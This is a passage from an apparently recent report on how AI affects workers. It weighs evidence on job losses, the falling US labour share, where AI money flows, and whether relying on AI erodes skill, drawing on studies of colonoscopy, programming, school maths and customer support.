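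The estimate for later groups is not very precise, though. The lost jobs amounted to 0.66% of all young women in this category, including those at school or at home. The estimated effect on their employment was close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points, which is larger than the job loss itself, to a rise of about 0.9. Feigenbaum and Gross also cannot rule out that wages rose or fell by up to 10%. New jobs did not appear automatically either, as the recovery was weaker in factory towns and in places that the Great Depression had hit hard.

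### Where AI differs from looms and switchboards

The task model applies to AI without change, since it only requires machines to take over tasks they can do more cheaply than people. The history also gives good reason to expect AI to hurt some workers more than others. Experienced weavers and older operators had the most to lose and the least time to start again, while unions protected some metalworkers from the same machines that put others out of work.

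New work is less certain to appear for the next generation. Automatic switches could connect calls but could not type a letter, so a girl who might have become an operator could become a typist. AI can answer the telephone and write the letter. It may also be able to do new tasks as soon as they are invented, and new tasks help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that AI could affect a much larger share of jobs, but in 2024 they doubted that many individual uses of it would displace a group as large as the operators. Their doubt is harder to share now that the same few models can write programs and deal with customers.

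Earlier machines also spread slowly. Inventors developed automatic telephone switching in the 1880s, but AT&T, which had to replace equipment in one exchange after another, took nearly a century to automate its network (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). An office can start using an AI model over the internet in an afternoon, though it may take years to reorganise its work around the model.

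Dial telephones did most harm to women who already worked as operators, but early signs suggest that AI may do most harm to young workers, whose numbers fell in the Stanford study of occupations exposed to AI. Whether AI caused that fall is disputed. If it did, young people may not be able to avoid the harm just by choosing another office job.

Firms kept skilled machinists beside numerically controlled tools because an error could ruin an expensive part. Employers have the same reason to keep a programmer who checks an AI model's code, but that reason weakens as the model makes fewer mistakes.

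### Calculators and autopilots

The weavers still knew how to weave when nobody would pay them properly for it. Calculators and autopilots, however, might affect people's abilities, because they take over mental work that people would otherwise practise. Researchers have tested how people perform without these tools.

When cheap calculators reached schools in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that children would never learn arithmetic. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) combined the results of 79 studies in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept up their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils often improved. The exception was American fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Aimee Ellington (2003) combined the results of 54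 studies and found mixed effects when pupils took tests without calculators, but no sign that calculators had hindered their learning.

These studies of skill formation are reassuring about a tool that teachers controlled. The pupils still had arithmetic lessons and practised by hand. A pupil with a calculator also still has to decide whether to multiply or divide. A chatbot can read the problem, choose the method and write out the answer, so a good result with calculators is weak evidence about pupils who let a chatbot do all of it.

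Airline pilots are a better test of skill loss, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of each flight supervising an autopilot. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

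A larger study found that pilots' handling of the plane suffers too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings each month, kept to the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Lack of practice is the most likely reason, though pilots weren't assigned to these jobs at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The result fits what Casner and colleagues saw.

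If mental skills fade faster than physical ones, as the simulator study suggests, AI could erode skill more than an autopilot does, because it takes over mainly mental work. A later section covers experiments on AI users that test this directly. Aviation also has safeguards that most professions lack. Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Few employers regularly test whether their programmers or accountants can still do the job without software.

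## Who has gained from AI so far

In 2026, American workers' pay is rising slightly faster than prices, unlike the pay of the handloom weavers, which collapsed while their industry grew. But output is growing faster than pay, so a larger share of it goes to owners. It is much harder to establish whether AI is responsible.

### The labour share and corporate profits

The labour share of American business output fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Second Quarter 2026, Revised*. The share was 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, as the newsletter Popular Information notes.

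The next release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), came out on 5 November and put the third quarter at 53.0%. This was another record low, not a recovery, because the Bureau had meanwhile revised its figures for pay and output back to 2021. Its published indexes show what the revision did to earlier quarters, since

labour share = labour cost per unit of output ÷ price of a unit of output

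| Period | Labour share |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Average for 2017 | about 56.5% |
| First quarter of 2024 | about 54.7% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | about 53.9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 53.4% (52.8% before the revision) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

The figures marked "about" are this report's calculations from those indexes. Businesses outside farming produce about 76% of an economy worth roughly $33 trillion a year, so each percentage point of their output is worth about $250 billion. If workers still received the same share as in 2000, they would get about $2.7 trillion a year more from the same output.

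In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 4.5%, or 1.0% after consumer price inflation. But workers produced 2.1% more per hour, and the prices of business output rose 4.1%. The value of an hour's output therefore rose by a little over 6%, more than pay, so the labour share fell by almost a percentage point even though workers could buy slightly more.

Profits grew much faster than pay. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reported that they rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter, after rising by $74.4 billion in the first. By the third quarter they had reached $4.42 trillion, or 13.37% of gross domestic product (GDP), according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). Profits were 23% higher than a year earlier, while GDP grew by 6% before adjusting for inflation.

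International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts workers' share at 49.6%, lower than the 53.0% above because it compares employees' pay with all income in the economy, including rents and the income of government and households. On this measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

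Both measures have weaknesses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can't observe how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work, so it assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), attributed about a third of the fall in labor's share up to then to the way statisticians handled the self-employed. The Bureau's series leaves out owner-occupied housing, so Rognlie's point about rising housing income is less of a problem for it.

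### Why the fall doesn't show that AI is the cause

Most of the fall in labor's share of US national income came too early for AI to have caused it. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) describes a November speech in which the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to drop in 2001. It has fallen 10.9 percentage points since 2000, and about 7.4 of those were lost by 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared. About 1.7 points have been lost since early 2024, which is worth some $400 billion a year. That is the most AI could have cost workers in that time if the share would otherwise have held steady, though the loss could be larger if the share would otherwise have risen.

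GDN Online attributes the long decline in the labour share to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, and more recently to automation and potentially AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, that the productivity gains behind record profits largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and firms hiring less after overhiring following the pandemic. Daco still expects technological advances like AI to benefit a few large firms at first, and he sees nothing that would stop the labour share from falling below 50%.

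Oil probably explains part of the drop in 2026, because higher oil prices raise oil companies' profits whether or not they use AI. Roytburg describes oil-driven inflation in the spring and summer. In the second quarter, the prices of business output rose at an annual rate of 7.0%, while labour costs per unit rose at 1.9%.

*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, compares the recent fall in labor's share of income with earlier ones. According to S&P Global (2026), the blog's economists found that the share fell much as it had around earlier recessions, and one of them, Richard Audoly, said it seemed to be falling in all industries. If AI were the main cause, the share should have fallen most in industries that use AI heavily, such as software, and only slightly in those that hardly use it.

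Two other findings support this. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* quotes a note in which Michael Feroli of JPMorgan found that the return on capital moved to a higher level after the pandemic. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a jobs website, reported that total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain, slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. Companies were buying a great deal of AI equipment, but it had not yet made them noticeably more efficient, so they had few if any savings from AI to pass on to shareholders.

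### Does AI investment crowd out jobs?

AI could hurt workers without replacing any of them, by using up money that would otherwise have paid for their equipment. Krugman (2026) made this argument in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* in October. In June he had doubted that AI would do labour much harm, but the scale of spending on data centres changed his mind.

Krugman starts from an estimate by the Columbia University economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that a typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. Once built, it employs perhaps 50 to 150 people. The average American worker uses about $700,000 worth of buildings, machines and other fixed assets, so the same money invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the big cloud companies to spend over $10 trillion on data centres through 2032. Krugman calculates that this capital will employ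 roughly ten million fewer people than it would elsewhere.

He expects lower wages rather than ten million more unemployed, because people would still find work but would compete for jobs with less equipment. The idea comes from Ricardo's example of the farmer who replaces men with horses.

The assumption that a dollar spent on AI is a dollar lost to other investment is weak. *AI Versus Everything Else* (Krugman, 2026) supports it with a chart of investment since the start of 2023, in which technology spending rose as a share of GDP while all other investment fell. Krugman argues that when the economy is near full employment, heavy borrowing by one industry raises interest rates for the rest. Data centres also compete with other firms for electricity and memory chips. But the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March 2022 to fight inflation, and many offices stood half empty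 after the pandemic, so other investment might have fallen even without data centres.

Goldman Sachs economists tried to estimate the effect of AI borrowing separately. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports that they put AI investment at about $600 billion in 2026, and found that it had raised companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and perhaps reduced other investment by $10 billion. Krugman's figure of $700,000 per worker shows why the size of this effect matters.

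| Other investment lost for each dollar of AI investment | Lost in 2026 | Jobs it would have supported |
|---|---|---|
| One dollar, as Krugman assumes | $600 billion | about 860,000 |
| 50 cents | $300 billion | about 430,000 |
| Under 2 cents, Goldman's estimate for borrowing costs | $10 billion | about 14,000 |

Goldman's figure understates the total. Its economists also found that data centres draw builders and equipment away from other projects, because data centre work offers more than twice the profit margin. They found too that companies pay for AI by cutting other software. The estimate dates from August, and by October Krugman was blaming a surge in long-term interest rates mainly on AI.

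Foreign money could make the effect smaller. In the 1990s, investment outside technology rose during the technology boom, largely because foreigners financed it. Much of today's equipment comes from abroad. Roytburg puts net imports of large computers at $450 billion a year, up from about $50 billion through 2023. Krugman finds no matching surge of foreign investment in the balance of payments. If he is right, Americans are paying for the computers by cutting other spending or investment, though some of what they cut may not have created permanent jobs either, such as building new houses.

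Krugman's comparison of jobs per dollar is sound, and data centres clearly displace some other construction and technology spending. But the ten million figure holds only if they displace other investment nearly dollar for dollar for years, and his charts don't establish that.

### Where the money goes

So far the clearest winners are the companies that sell chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reported a net profit of about $120 billion on sales of $216 billion in the year to January 2026. Three years earlier it had made $4.4 billion on sales of $27 billion. Competition has pushed down the price of using AI models, but a developer who wants to train one has few alternatives to Nvidia.

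Cloud companies buy most of these chips and rent out the computing power. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held just over 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025. They also own stakes in some of their customers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

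The labs have mostly spent more than they earned. OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and used up $2.5 billion in cash, according to accounts seen by The Information, a technology news site. Sales at the leading labs have grown greatly since then, but Anthropic still raised more money from investors in its record share sale of November 2026. Much of what a lab raises goes to cloud companies and chip makers, so a lab can enrich its suppliers for years without making a profit. Its founders and staff can also grow rich as their shares rise in value.

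Cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of their own profits, but they increasingly rely on landlords, bonds and private lenders, according to Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, a summary of research by Van Nieuwerburgh. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt that funds computing for Anthropic. About $35 billion pays for Google's AI chips, and the chip designer Broadcom has agreed to support much of that financing if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres that Anthropic leases from Fluidstack, and Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying. Google also invests in Anthropic, so trouble there could cost it money as an investor, a chip supplier and a backer of Fluidstack.

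The Bank of England warned about such arrangements in late November. According to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026), the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank also thought share prices looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect. A crash would make the owners of AI companies poorer, but it could also hurt savers whose pension funds hold the bonds, and workers whose employers could no longer borrow.

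Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, objects that wages and salaries are only part of the income that growth produces. Workers can also be shareholders, and an employee with a pension fund gains something when Nvidia's share price rises, but most gain very little. The richest 1% of American households own about half of the shares and share funds that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1%, according to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts. If those holdings rose by $1 trillion, divided in proportion to what households already own, the average household in the poorer half would gain about $150 and the average household in the top 1% about $370,000.

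The fortunes of about 20 Americans equal 12% of a year's national output, according to data from the economists Gabriel Zucman and Emmanuel Saez in NJFAC's *Falling wages, surging wealth* (2026). In the late nineteenth century, the fortunes of the same fraction of the population equaled about 3%. Today's fortunes didn't all come from AI. They consist largely of shares, whose price depends on expected future profits, though owners can already borrow against them or spend them on politics. Chip makers' profits are money that customers have already paid, while the value of an AI lab is mostly an estimate of what customers will pay later.

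### Young workers in the payroll data

The finding of a 16% fall in young workers' employment, mentioned earlier, comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). They used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, with programming and customer service near the top, and tracked employment in each age group from late 2022.

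The 16% figure compares employment among young people in the most exposed occupations with employment among those in the least exposed ones. Suppose a firm had 100 young workers in each group, and three years later had 92 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others. Employment in the exposed jobs is then about 16% lower than if it had grown like the rest, although it fell by only eight jobs. The study makes these comparisons within the same firm and month, so a bad year for the whole company can't explain the gap. Pay hardly changed. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do tasks.

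Comparing jobs within a firm gives better evidence than simply counting programmers, but it can't rule out earlier over-hiring as a cause of the fall. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped. A hiring freeze shrinks the group aged 22 to 25, because people turn 26 and nobody replaces them, while the number of older workers holds up. If firms froze hiring for programmers more than for receptionists, the data would look much the same whether the reason was AI or over-hiring. Morgan Frank's finding that the weakness began before ChatGPT supports over-hiring as the explanation for at least part of the fall.

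*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) uses CVs and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised for people to bring generative AI into its work. From early 2023, adopters employed fewer junior staff relative to other firms, while the number of senior staff they employed kept growing. They reduced junior staff mainly by hiring fewer rather than by firing. But firms chose whether to adopt, and those that did may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

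Hiring cuts of this kind barely show up in the usual signs of a weak labour market. International Business Times reported in December 2026 that weekly claims for unemployment benefit had dropped to their lowest in decades. But most claims come from people who have lost jobs, and a graduate who never found a first job usually can't claim.

### Danish registers and call centres

Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, teaching and software development, and was linked to Denmark's official records of every worker's earnings and hours. Some employers encouraged staff to use chatbots and others didn't, so the researchers could compare changes in pay between the two groups of workers.

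One study found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the occupations it covered, and its confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time. A saving that small would be hard to see in anyone's pay even if employers passed all of it on.

The Danish result is strong evidence that chatbots had not cut the pay of people already in these jobs by 2024. It is weaker evidence about 2026, when AI agents can often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day. It also conflicts with the American payroll study less than it seems to, because both found that pay barely moved, and the American job losses were among people at the very start of their careers. An accounting firm, for example, can keep paying its experienced staff the same salaries while it stops recruiting trainees.

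Call centres are a good place to look for losses, since AI can now handle much of the conversation. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, found that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries as chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

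This fits displacement by AI, but the main evidence for that is the timing. Firms can also close American call centres because they have moved the work abroad. The Philippine industry association says the country's call centres and business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026). The fall of 5.3% in almost three years is also much smaller than the near-disappearance of telephone operators, and small enough that Acemoğlu could reasonably say in August that customer-service employment had barely changed.

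### What would show that AI is shifting income to owners

To show that AI is responsible, researchers would have to track both pay and profits at firms that adopted it at different times, as Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that installed dial telephones in different years. Suppose workers receive 60% of the value added at each of two groups of insurers. One group adopts AI for claims, and its labour share falls to 55%. The other group doesn't, and its labour share falls to 58%. If the two shares had moved together before, the best estimate of AI's effect is a fall of three percentage points. Higher profits at the first group would show that the money went to its owners. If its profits did not rise, the savings might have gone to customers as lower prices or to AI companies as fees.

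Even that comparison could miss part of the effect. Autor, Dorn and colleagues found in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that much of the earlier decline in America's labour share came from business moving to large, profitable firms that spend little of their revenue on pay. Suppose such a firm pays 30% of its value added as wages, and the rest of its industry pays 70%. If the firm grows from a tenth of the industry to a fifth, the industry's labour share falls from 66% to 62%, though no firm has changed the share it pays. If AI helps the largest firms grow, as Daco expects, researchers would have to measure whole industries as well as individual firms.

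The case against AI would be much stronger if the labour share began to fall fastest in the industries that use AI most, while total factor productivity growth in those industries sped up and pay growth did not. The case would be weaker if the labour share recovered once oil prices fell, or if it kept falling just as quickly in industries that barely use AI. Payroll and tax records already cover pay and profits, but it is harder to find out which firms use AI, how much they spend on it and which tasks they use it for.

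## Whether using AI weakens skill

Payroll records show who still has a job, but they don't show how well that person could do it without software. To find out, researchers have to switch the software off and compare people who have been using it with similar people who haven't. The comparison they need is what *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the skilling effect:

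skilling effect = unaided performance after a period with AI − unaided performance after the same period without AI

If the result is negative, people are worse at the task than they would have been if they had never used AI. This can happen because an expert lost skill or because a beginner never gained it. How skilled they would have been without AI is hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same doctor spending the same three months both with and without AI.

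### Polish colonoscopies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible adenomas in the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that installed this software in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the software was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was installed and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

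Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations done with the software off (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and chance alone is unlikely to explain that. If AI caused the fall, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier.

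Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when AI was on, which suggests the doctors were relying on the software to point things out.

The study had no group of doctors who continued without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the software from anything else that changed that winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, mentions the season and a different mix of patients as other possible causes. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived. The centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382.

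Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), thought this heavier workload might have tired the doctors. That is possible, but the count leaves out the screening examinations that had just stopped, so total workload may have risen much less. The change in patients is a more serious problem, because people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in detection, but they did not know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients.

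On days when AI was on, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, more than on days without AI but fewer than before the software arrived. Detection would fall on both kinds of day if the new patients had fewer adenomas or if the doctors had become generally less attentive, so these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The fall was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, and the men's fall could be chance. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. This may be partly regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

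Critics also point out that the doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before (0.062 per examination before, 0.063 after). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is fair but not decisive, because advanced adenomas are usually larger, and a doctor who has become less careful might miss only the small ones.

Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits instead. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a similar explanation, called skill reallocation. If software reliably spots growths, a doctor may put less effort into spotting them and more into examining every fold of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. A changed habit should be easier to reverse than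 a lost skill, though a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way. Budzyń and two co-authors replied in the same issue that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that the field now needed proper trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Norway and Japan

Two later studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, with each doctor working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both this study and the Polish one, so the conflicting results do not come from opposing research groups. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma (Poland) or any polyp of at least 5 millimetres (Norway), so only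 comparisons along a row are meaningful.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Afterwards, the group's average stayed above its starting level by about half of that gain, but the three doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the average. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations, the difference almost disappeared. So there was no sign that AI had taught these doctors to find more polyps or made them worse at it.

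The result for experienced doctors is only weakly reassuring. The confidence interval for their detection rate extends down to roughly 23%, so the study can't rule out a fall of five points, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, which would make a loss of skill unlikely.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Perhaps AI makes doctors less attentive while they expect to have it, and the effect wears off after they stop using it.

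The Japanese evidence counts against this explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, so AI was in regular use there too, and for much longer than three months. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years, and the doctors who had started with high detection rates got better. But doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide a small harmful effect of AI.

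A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out a more worrying result in the study's supplementary data. Doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers when working without AI. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with tiny, mostly harmless growths. The study didn't assign patients to rooms at random, so sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI. But if the letter is right, the harm occurs while doctors are using AI, and a study of their unaided skill would miss it.

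The clearest case of experts forgetting how to do their work involves older software. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila looked at accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When their firm removed it, they could no longer do several of their routine tasks. Nobody has used today's AI for that long. The Norwegian and Japanese results suggest that the Polish result was more local than general over the first few years of use. They provide little evidence about what happens after a decade in which experts hardly practise.

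### Learning a new programming library

Beginners are easier to study because researchers can decide at random who gets help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

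The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those without it, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The most natural explanation is that the programmers without AI made more mistakes and had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The time saved was small partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

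Anthropic, where Tamkin works, published a breakdown of the results by how people had used the assistant, based on recordings of their screens.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
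| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the programmers without AI. Those who had the assistant fix their errors were the slowest and scored the worst on the quiz. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. A curious programmer might ask more questions and also score higher even without AI. The 86% comes from two people, so it isn't good evidence that having AI write the code first is the best way to learn.

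The quiz came straight after the task, and the researchers had encouraged people to work fast. A programmer with a deadline may sensibly put off understanding a library until it matters. But later tests on other groups have found similar gaps. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with ChatGPT scored 89% on a programming task, against 69% for 26 students without it. On a quiz about the work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, they scored 39% and 52%. Both groups had forgotten little, so the students with ChatGPT had learned less in the first place.

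*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews other experiments of this kind. In one, by Barcaui, students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than other students on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, by Liu and colleagues, people did worse without AI after using it only briefly, though that study is also about how soon people give up.

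The measured effect of AI on skill can depend on how researchers test people. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined studies of programming and found significant gains in learning only when students could still use AI in the test. If a school lets pupils use AI in exams, their marks could therefore rise even if they learn no more than before.

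### Answers and hints in mathematics lessons

In the best-known school experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey four 90-minute mathematics sessions, in which they practised problems and then took an exam without help. For the practice, some students had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints rather than solutions, and a control group had only their usual materials.

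| | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% better | No significant difference |

Reports often describe both this result and Shen and Tamkin's as "17% lower", but the gap in Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers was larger. It was 17 percentage points, a relative fall of about 25%, while the figures in this table are already relative.

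The students with the ordinary chatbot solved more problems in practice but knew less afterwards, probably because many of them had asked for the answers. Changing the chatbot's instructions to make it act as a tutor removed most or all of the harm. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) says the change eliminated the decline entirely, but a finding of no significant difference doesn't establish that. The tutor also didn't improve exam results, even though its users did more than twice as well in practice. With either version, practice results were a poor guide to how much students had learned.

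Other trials have found gains. Fan reports one by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which 211 people took supervised tests without AI. Those who had used an assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain went mainly to people who had asked the assistant for explanations. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class in a Harvard physics course. The 194 students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The researchers had designed the tutor to take students through a problem one step at a time and to keep them from skipping to the answer.

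AI can also help people learn by judging their work instead of doing it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026) with 968 people, participants practised writing empathetic replies and AI commented on them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most of the measures, which is a large effect. But AI can also leave too much to the learner. In a university trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, students who received only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than students the AI told what to fix.

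*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later colonoscopies of six doctors, some of whom had trained with AI that marks polyps. Those trained with AI performed better. Six doctors are too few to establish much, but the result is evidence against the fear that trainees who start with AI never learn to look for polyps themselves.

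Students outside an experiment rarely have a tutor that withholds the answer. Anthropic classified about 47% of more than 570,000 student conversations with its Claude chatbot as "direct", meaning the student asked for something and received it with little further discussion. The conversations don't show whether those students thought hard about the result afterwards. Fan also cites a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and their scores fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. Other things also changed in those years, but one would expect this pattern if many students had ChatGPT do the work.

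Much of this research is weak. Fan mentions a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet a minimum standard. Fan also mentions an analysis of mathematics teaching that found a moderate average benefit from AI, but strong signs that journals publish favourable results more readily. The better experiments include both clear harm and clear benefit, so the range of results matters more than the average.

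### A tool that taught customer-support staff

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied learning on the job in *Generative AI at Work*. They followed about 5,000 people who answered customers' questions by text chat for a large software company. The company gave them an AI tool at different times, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with staff who did not yet. The tool read each conversation and suggested replies, which the worker could use, change or ignore. It was trained on past chats, including data on which replies had worked best for the company's top performers.

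Workers with the tool resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced and least skilled workers improved by roughly a third. Workers with two months in the job did as well with AI as those with more than six months did without it. The most experienced workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work declined a little.

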